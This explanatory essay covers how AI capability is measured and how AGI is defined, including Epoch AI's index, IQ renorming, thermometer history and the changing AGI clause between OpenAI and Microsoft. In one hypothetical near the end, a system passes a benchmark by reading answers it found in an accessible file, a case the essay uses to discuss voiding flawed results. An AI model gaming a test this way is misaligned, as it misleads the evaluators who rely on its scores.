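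The scale's zero point and unit are both arbitrary. For example, adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them, and so all the predictions, unchanged. Ho and colleagues therefore set the scale by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the estimated capabilities of GPT-4 and GPT-5 were 1.60 and 2.65. The public index instead fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. Like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, this changes the numbers but not which model is ahead.

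The slopes matter because some benchmarks cover a much wider range of ability than others. In Epoch AI's example, ARC-AGI version 1 and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model has to gain about 13 points on the index to go from 20 to 80 per cent on ARC-AGI, but about 35 points to do so on WeirdML. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models whose ability is close to its difficulty, while WeirdML can separate models over a wider range.

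According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combined 41 benchmarks by mid-2026. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, ahead of GPT-6 Astra's 169. That puts Fable 5.2 further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. ARC-AGI version 1 could hardly have shown the gap between the two leaders, since the index's formula gives them expected scores of 99.3 and 99.8 per cent on that test.

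Epoch AI also publishes a range of plausible values for each model. Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that Astra is more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 at 72 per cent, and the probability that it is more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 at 99 per cent. These figures depend partly on technical choices, such as how to treat a perfect score, which under the formula only infinite ability would guarantee. Epoch AI treats 100 per cent as 99.9. On ARC-AGI alone, a score of 99.9 would place a model 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a score of 99 would place it only 22 points above. Tim H (2026) pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the treatment of perfect scores affects the index.

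Ho and colleagues checked how well a single capability number for each model could reproduce its scores. On average, this number accounted for 71 per cent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results, and 81 per cent on those with more than 40. The researchers had estimated the numbers from these same scores, so the check shows that one number summarises a model's scores fairly well, but not that it predicts new ones.

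A second check used separate data from METR, a group that evaluates AI models. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues used about 60 per cent of METR's models to find the relationship between capability and time horizon, then tested it on the rest, where it accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This is better evidence, although METR's tasks all involve software and resemble some of the benchmarks in the index.

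### What does one number hide?

The index assumes that a single number can sum up a model's ability, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They used a single number for simplicity, and it works because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did the reverse.

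Epoch AI now publishes separate scores for some fields. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gave Astra 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall but 167 for software engineering, so the overall ranking would have misled a company choosing a model to write code.

When a model's abilities are uneven, its score on the index also depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI adds. Suppose one model has an ability of 160 in coding and 140 with images, while another has 150 in both. The models tie at 150 if the index gives the two skills equal weight. But if new coding benchmarks raise the weight of coding to three-quarters, the first model rises to 155 and takes the lead, although neither model has changed.

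Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, suspects that something like this has already happened. Ho and colleagues found that the rate of progress on their scale nearly doubled in spring 2024. Models that reason at length before answering arrived later that year, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which suit those models. Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive, and adds that METR's time horizons may not independently confirm the acceleration, because METR also joined easier tests to harder ones at about the same point.

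Comparison gets even harder when the scale includes people as well as models. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and score near chance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, whereas many models show the opposite pattern, so no single order of difficulty fits both groups. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, therefore rates every person and model on four abilities: fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities (carrying out long tasks), and an ability that covers older question-answering tests.

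At the end of August 2026, just before the release of Astra, the leading models were above every group of people on scientific knowledge, including committees of experts. On long tasks they were about level with skilled generalists. On fluid intelligence they had probably passed the average person but not the experts. This last result is uncertain because the models were still below the average person in four of the Policy Lab's ten runs of the calculation. The data could support more than one answer because only 6 per cent of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score.

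The order of the models on the index is more certain than the size of the gaps between them. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise of ten points should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale. Lewis objects that this equality comes from the curve Epoch AI assumed for every benchmark, and that other curves can fit the scores as well. When the index was launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady progress on the index would look exponential on METR's scale. Education researchers have a similar problem when they link tests for children of different ages, because one method can show progress speeding up through school while another shows it slowing down. A claim that AI is "halfway to AGI" on the index would therefore mean very little.

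### Renorming IQ tests

Psychologists have been revising IQ tests for about a century without discarding the old results. They give each version to a new, large sample of people and set that sample's average score at 100. In many countries during the twentieth century, people who took an older version scored well above 100 on average. This rise in performance is called the Flynn effect, after James Flynn.

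Suppose performance on IQ tests rises by 3 points a decade. Someone who is average in 2020 will score 100 on a test from 2020 and 106 on one from 2000. Both scores are correct, because the first compares this person with the people of 2020 and the second with those of 2000. If enough people take both tests, psychologists can work out the difference and keep using the old records.

Renorming changes what a fixed pass mark requires. Psychologists have often used a score of about 70 as one criterion for diagnosing an intellectual disability. A person who scores 74 on a twenty-year-old test might score 68 on a new one, below the cutoff. Similarly, an AGI standard of "an IQ of 100" would require better performance each time psychologists renormed the test.

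If an index set the average new model at 100 every year, that average would stay at 100 even if models improved for decades. Epoch AI's index avoids this by keeping GPT-5 at 150 however good later models become.

The comparison with IQ fails because AI models have no natural population like a country's adults. A company can release one large upgrade or a hundred small ones, and that choice would change the average model without making AI any better. Renorming on people avoids this problem, but the tests may not measure the same thing in people and machines. Lewis thinks a single scale works within each group because people's brains are broadly alike and so are language models. He expects such a scale would work much less well if the two groups swapped tests.

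### How thermometers corrected one another

Scientists made useful thermometers long before they knew what temperature was. NYU's lecture notes *Inventing Temperature* go through a book on this history by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman kept his own standards "without any agreement or reference to one another", so nobody could tell what the degrees on a thermometer meant.

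Thermometer makers needed fixed points, such as the boiling point of water, to compare their instruments. But they couldn't be sure that water always boils at the same temperature without a thermometer they already trusted. Making the boiling point reliable took a lot of work, and in 1776 the Royal Society appointed a committee to address the problem, according to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*.

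Even thermometers that agreed at the fixed points disagreed in between. Thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water can all be set to read 0 in ice and 100 in boiling water, but when the mercury one reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26, according to figures NYU takes from Chang. To find out which liquid expands evenly, scientists would have needed to know the true temperature already.

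Chang's solution is "epistemic iteration", in which scientists start with an imperfect standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. In The HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, he calls the starting foundation "provisional". People originally judged heat by touch, and they trusted early thermometers because the readings mostly agreed with touch. Later they trusted thermometers enough to conclude that touch was sometimes wrong, as when the same lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one.

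The same thing happened at temperatures too high for ordinary thermometers. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, but Chang argues that each was as poorly established as Wedgwood's. NYU quotes him as saying that their "main strength was in their agreement with each other."

Early thermometers, like the goldsmiths' acid, were useful before anyone could say exactly what they measured. Much of the credibility of Epoch AI's index also comes from agreement among imperfect tests.

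But AGI differs from temperature in ways that make success less likely. Different thermometers mostly ranked objects in the same order, even when they gave different answers about how much hotter one was than another, but AI benchmarks often rank models in different orders. Companies also train their models to do well on benchmarks, and nothing like this happens when a thermometer measures water. In the nineteenth century, thermodynamics gave temperature a meaning that didn't depend on any particular liquid, but as Lewis points out, nobody has a comparable theory of intelligence.

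Such a theory might not be enough. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) compares Chang's account with attempts to measure quality of life, and argues that the meaning of quality of life, unlike that of temperature, can't be standardised. AGI seems more like quality of life, because any definition of AGI involves value judgements.

### Should benchmark designers give up on generality?

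In *Benchmarks as Microscopes*, Saxon, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) call for AI testing to become its own discipline, "model metrology", named after the science of measurement. Early astronomers and biologists built their own telescopes and microscopes until specialists took over. But most AI benchmarks still come from the community that builds the models, whose members are rewarded for citations or for showing that their product is the best.

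Saxon and colleagues doubt that benchmarks can measure general ability, even in combination, so a better index would not satisfy them. They prefer tests of particular jobs, with fresh test cases each time. Their example is Air Canada, which had to honour a discount that its chatbot had wrongly promised a customer. A general benchmark would probably not have predicted the mistake, but the airline could have tested the chatbot against its own refund policy.

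Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* also criticizes benchmark designers for rarely checking what their tests measure. It proposes using methods from psychology, including item response theory, so it is more favorable to the approach behind Epoch AI's index.

Saxon and colleagues' advice to use specific tests is surely right for an airline. It is harder to follow for AGI, which is general by definition. A tester could combine hundreds of specific tests, but would then have to choose which jobs to include and how much each should count.

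### Where on the scale does AGI begin?

A common scale would let people set a pass mark that they could keep using after the tests are replaced. Someone could announce in 2026 that a model counts as AGI if it reaches 180 on Epoch AI's index. Testers in 2030 could apply that pass mark using benchmarks that didn't exist in 2026, provided that enough models had been tested on both the old and the new ones.

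Anyone who sets a pass mark on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, would have to say which version they mean. Lee gave Astra a score of 166, but by November its score was 169. Epoch AI had changed its method in the meantime. Barry (2026) justifies the change in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* on the grounds that the new method estimates uncertainty better. Bogaart and colleagues say the change moved scores by only about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. New benchmark results may account for some of the rise. With a pass mark of 168, Astra would have failed at first and passed by November without anybody improving it.

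The harder problem is justifying 180, or any other number. A model that scores 180 should get about half marks on a benchmark whose difficulty is 180, but this doesn't show whether it matches a well-educated adult. Leading the index also doesn't show that a model can do a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 did much better than GPT-6.2 Astra, though the two were roughly tied at the top of the index.

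Scientists could mark the boiling point on a thermometer because they could see the water boil. Nobody has seen a comparable change in AI models at a particular score, so anyone who wants to mark the start of AGI on the index has to choose a number and persuade others to accept it.

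## Who may change the standard, and under what rules?

OpenAI and Microsoft needed only each other's agreement to change their rules for deciding whether OpenAI had built AGI. Under a contract dating from 2019, Microsoft would have lost valuable rights if OpenAI was found to have done so. The companies changed the rules more than once, and in April 2026 they removed the provision that tied Microsoft's rights to AGI. They never published the contract, so this history relies on their announcements and, for one important stage, on press reports.

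### The board's decision

Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces the clause to July 2019, when OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. According to a page on OpenAI's website, which VentureBeat quoted in November 2023, the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit would decide when the company had attained AGI, and Microsoft's licences would not cover the AGI system. The directors would apply the standard in OpenAI's charter, which set no benchmark or pass mark.

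If the board had declared AGI early, OpenAI could have sold its best technology elsewhere, and Microsoft would have lost access to it. Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019, according to Fortune (2025). The main safeguard was that most of the directors held no shares in OpenAI. Anthony Casey, a law professor, told VentureBeat that leaving such a decision to a board was unusual but probably legal, and that it could lead to a "big dispute". Helen Toner, one of the six directors, now suggests that people stop using the term "AGI".

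### The reported profit threshold

In December 2024 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported on an undisclosed agreement the companies had made in 2023. According to the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion.

Other outlets retold this with differences that would matter in court. heise online's *General artificial intelligence* describes a model as AGI as soon as it generates $100 billion in profit. But the original passage requires only the ability to generate that profit, and its "only when" makes the ability necessary, not sufficient. The Decoder treats the profit as an extra condition, so a system that could earn $100 billion from advertising wouldn't be AGI unless it also outperformed people at most commercially valuable work.

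The threshold protected Microsoft, because OpenAI couldn't cut it off until OpenAI had systems that could earn enough to pay its early investors in full. That looked a long way off, since OpenAI didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. Reports differ on how much Microsoft still stood to lose. According to a report cited by heise online, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology at AGI, whereas a source cited by The Decoder said Microsoft would get everything OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it had reached AGI.

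### The expert panel

By 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft disagreed about how close AGI was, and each company's view suited its financial interests. According to a press report summarised by OODA Loop, OpenAI executives, including chief executive Sam Altman, believed they could soon declare AGI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, doubted that anyone could reach it, and Microsoft was pushing to remove the clause.

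On 28 October 2025 OpenAI (2025) published the main terms of a new agreement. OpenAI would still declare AGI, but an independent expert panel would have to verify the declaration. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* noted that outsiders did not know how the panel would work or what definition of AGI it would use.

A verified declaration would still have been worth a lot of money to OpenAI. It was reportedly paying Microsoft about 20 per cent of its revenue, and these payments would stop once the panel verified AGI. If OpenAI's annual revenue were $50 billion, it would save $10 billion a year. Microsoft owned about 27 per cent of OpenAI, so it would get back at most $2.7 billion of that through its shares and would be at least $7.3 billion a year worse off. Both companies therefore had good reason to want somebody else to check the declaration.

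The panel could only check a declaration OpenAI had already made. It could therefore stop OpenAI from declaring AGI too early, but under the published terms neither the panel nor Microsoft could do anything if OpenAI built AGI and chose not to declare it. OpenAI had little financial reason to keep quiet at the time, but it might have had one if a government had put heavy duties on any company with an AGI.

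In February 2026, as OpenAI announced new investors and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft issued a joint statement to reassure people that their own agreement still stood. They confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding whether OpenAI had achieved it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). They didn't publish the definition, so outsiders couldn't tell whether it still included the $100 billion.

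### Dates instead of AGI

Two months later, the terms no longer included the trigger. The table compares the terms OpenAI published in October 2025 with those in OpenAI (2026), published on 27 April.

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to research methods | Until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever is first | Not mentioned |
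| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Cloud providers | Microsoft only for OpenAI's API until AGI, with some exceptions | Any |

Microsoft gained payments through 2030 that a declaration of AGI couldn't stop, and it no longer had to pay OpenAI a share of its own revenue. OpenAI gained a limit on what it owed and the freedom to sell through Microsoft's competitors, without needing a panel's agreement. The companies had replaced a condition they couldn't agree on with dates and a sum of money, which are much easier to check.

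The April announcement doesn't contain the term AGI. Willison inferred that the clause no longer applied from the statement that payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* gives the same interpretation. Greg Brockman confirmed this at the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September. According to a report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), a journalist asked him whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, and he answered that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger. Six months earlier, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, with billions of dollars depending on the answer, but by September 2026 OpenAI could welcome everyone to "the AGI era" without anyone having to verify the claim.

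### Five criteria and an audit

The contract is one of the cases that Aguilera Briones examines in his 2026 paper, which sets out a framework called DAF-AGI for judging definitions of AGI. He wants to know whether a definition is fit for adjudication, not whether it is true. He marks it low, partial or high on five criteria:

1. Operationalizability: testers can turn the definition into a test whose outcome competent people would agree on, and a system can fail it.
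2. Generality: a system has to show breadth, either across a range of domains chosen beforehand or by coping with conditions nobody prepared it for.
3. Autonomy: the definition makes clear whether a system must act on its own or may wait for instructions. Either answer earns a high mark.
4. Reference standard: the definition specifies whom or what the system has to match.
5. Procedural stability: the same rule gives comparable verdicts over time.

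Aguilera Briones adds an audit that records who wrote the definition, who has an interest in the verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can verify or appeal the verdict, and who may revise the definition. The audit is not scored, and he refuses to total the scores for the other five parts, because a total could hide the fact that an interested company controls a technically strong definition. He also warns against inferring a motive from an interest. Microsoft's doubts about AGI were convenient for Microsoft, but that doesn't make them insincere or wrong.

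For a high mark on stability, a definition has to meet four conditions:

- Its authors set the threshold before they see the results.
- They record every change, so that anyone can find out what the rule was on a given date.
- Results from earlier versions can still be interpreted.
- A revision applies only to results that nobody knows yet.

A definition gets a partial mark if its meaning stays broadly the same but someone could change at least one important part without recording the change. It gets a low mark if people can change the threshold, the tasks or the scoring after seeing the results, or without keeping a record that allows comparison over time. Who makes the change doesn't affect this mark, because the audit covers that separately.

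Aguilera Briones marked five kinds of definition for stability and gave none of them a high mark. OpenAI's charter got a partial mark because nothing specifies how to update the list of jobs as the economy changes. ARC-AGI also got a partial mark, because scores on versions 1 and 2 aren't directly comparable, although ARC Prize had published its revision, justified it and applied it only to future results. This seems too strict, since a result can be interpretable without being comparable. For example, o3's score of 87.5 per cent on version 1 means the same as it did in December 2024. Testers can use linking to compare it with later scores.

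### Applying the test to the contract

Aguilera Briones applied only the audit to the contract because he reserves the marks for definitions meant to describe or measure AGI. The stability test is still easy to apply.

Under the arrangement described on OpenAI's website in 2023, the threshold was not set beforehand. The directors could have decided what "most economically valuable work" meant after seeing a finished system. A threshold of $100 billion, if press reports are right, is much better, although someone would still have had to judge whether a system had the "ability" to earn that much. From October 2025, the panel presumably had the contractual definition to work from.

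OpenAI and Microsoft must have kept copies of what they signed, so they could have looked up the rule for any date. Outsiders learned about the profit threshold from a press leak at the end of 2024, and they have never seen the definition that was in force in February 2026.

The third condition hardly applies, because there is no public sign that OpenAI ever made a declaration under the clause. The changes of October 2025 and April 2026 therefore reversed no verdict and applied only to future ones. But OpenAI's executives reportedly thought in 2025 that they were close to declaring AGI, so the companies were negotiating with a particular verdict in mind. Even a revision that applies only to future results can favour whoever is better at predicting them, which will usually be the company that trains the models. It is therefore safer to settle the rules before anyone has a likely candidate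 for AGI.

For the two companies, the arrangement probably deserves a partial mark. For everybody else it deserves a low one.

The audit shows that OpenAI at first made the decision itself while having an interest in the verdict. In 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft handed part of the decision to outsiders but kept the power to revise the rules, and the public still had no way to appeal. Aguilera Briones counts two redesigns in seven years, and the profit threshold would be a third.

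Two companies can properly change a contract by mutual consent, but problems arise when other people rely on it. Suppose a country had passed a law in January 2026 imposing safety duties on any system that OpenAI's panel verified as AGI. In April the law might have lost its trigger without a vote in parliament. Aguilera Briones calls countries in this position "definition-takers". He wants them to be able to dispute a borrowed standard, certify systems against it themselves and refuse revisions they disagree with, though he doesn't think each of them needs to write its own.

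His marks call for some caution because he chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring himself. He acknowledges that no independent raters have tested whether they would reach the same marks. Such a test would take little work. He gave 25 marks, of which 13 were partial, 8 high and 4 low. Two people who assigned marks at random in those proportions would agree on about 10 of the 25, so independent raters would have to agree on well above that number to support his marks.

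### Correcting a standard or moving the goalposts

Whether a change counts as moving the goalposts depends on its purpose. Outsiders can rarely prove the purpose, but they can examine the reason given. If that reason would have been just as good had the verdict gone the other way, the change is probably a correction.

ARC Prize changed its scoring in April 2026 because a lucky human player could set a target that skill alone couldn't reach. The scoring had this flaw however well the models were doing. By contrast, Melanie Mitchell says people dropped physical tasks from their definitions of AGI because machines kept failing at them. They would not have had this reason to drop making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, for example, if robots had learned to do it by 1990.

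Even with a good reason to correct the standard, people should apply the correction to every system and keep the old verdicts on record with the version of the rules that produced them. It also helps to have someone without a stake approve the change. Aguilera Briones suspects that nobody capable of writing a definition of AGI is wholly disinterested, but a disinterested person to check one is easier to find.

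Outsiders can also look for bias in a reviser's past changes. If corrections are equally likely to help or hurt the person making them, the chance that six in a row all help is 1 in 64. A reviser with that record may have had a good reason for each change, but has probably overlooked other justified changes that would have hurt them.

Rules for changing a standard only work if there is already a standard. In late 2025 Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said they wanted a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. According to The Decoder, they said they would "define what that means" at that point. Nobody will be able to accuse them of changing the standard in 2028, because they will only just have set it.

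### A flaw exposed by success

The hardest case for these rules is a flaw that people discover only because a system has passed. Imagine a benchmark of 200 tasks with a pass mark of 80 per cent. A system solves 164 of them, or 82 per cent. Surprised, the testers read its work and find that the answers to 60 of the tasks were in a file that the system could open. It solved all 60 of those tasks, but only 104 of the other 140, or 74 per cent.

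Under strict prospective revision, the testers may repair the benchmark for the next system, but the current system's pass stands. One objection is that they would have to certify a result they know is invalid, which would be absurd if a company's payments or a country's safety rules depended on it. Aguilera Briones's stability test has no exception for a faulty benchmark.

But it would also be wrong to remove the 60 tasks and announce that the system has failed. The testers looked for flaws because they didn't like the result, and they stopped when they found one that changed it. Suppose the answer key was also wrong for 12 of the remaining 140 tasks, and the system lost marks for correct answers on all 12. Its real score would be 116, or 83 per cent, and it would have passed. Testers who check only the passes will tend to find the flaws that helped a system and miss the ones that hurt it.

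A better answer is to void the test, so that the system neither passes nor fails, and give it a new test without the flaw. When an exam paper leaks, exam boards can similarly ask students to sit another one instead of failing them all. Metaculus did something similar when it resolved its question about the Loebner medal as "Ambiguous", so that no forecaster gained or lost.

Voiding a pass has a very different effect from changing it to a failure. In the earlier example with three possible future standards, a pass raised a system's chance of eventually counting as AGI from about 0.38 to 0.695. If the tester voids the pass, the chance returns to about 0.38, but if the tester changes it to a failure, the chance drops to 0.056, even though the system hasn't failed a sound test.

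Sceptics could also abuse the power to void a result, by finding some fault in every test that a machine passes. No large benchmark is perfect, so they could usually find one quickly. To prevent this, the testers should write down the grounds for voiding before the test, such as leaked answers or a wrong answer key, and require that the fault be big enough to affect the verdict. The people who check the tasks shouldn't know which systems passed. The testers should also set a date for the new test, because otherwise a voided pass will amount to a failure.

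Voiding a result doesn't change the rules if they stated the grounds for doing so from the start. But some flaws will be of a kind that nobody anticipated, and then someone has to make a new rule after seeing the score. This is an exception to the principle that rule changes apply only to later tests. It seems tolerable if the adjudicator is independent and can only order another test, because then neither side can get the verdict it wants just by finding a flaw.

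A test can go exactly as planned and a pass can still show that it was a poor test. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in San Diego, nothing had leaked and the scoring was correct, but the interrogators turned out to be judging mostly style. There is no reason to void that result, though people can stop treating the test as a sign of general intelligence. If they do, a sceptic who spent years citing chatbots that failed the test has to give up those results too.

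In a bet or a contract, the parties may have to honour a flawed result because they agreed to be bound by the test, good or bad. They can also agree on a deadline for challenges, after which even a flawed verdict binds them, whatever scientists think of it. The terms OpenAI published in October 2025 included no such deadline. If the panel had verified AGI based on a leaked test, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would have stopped, and the published terms left open whether they would have resumed once somebody found the leak.
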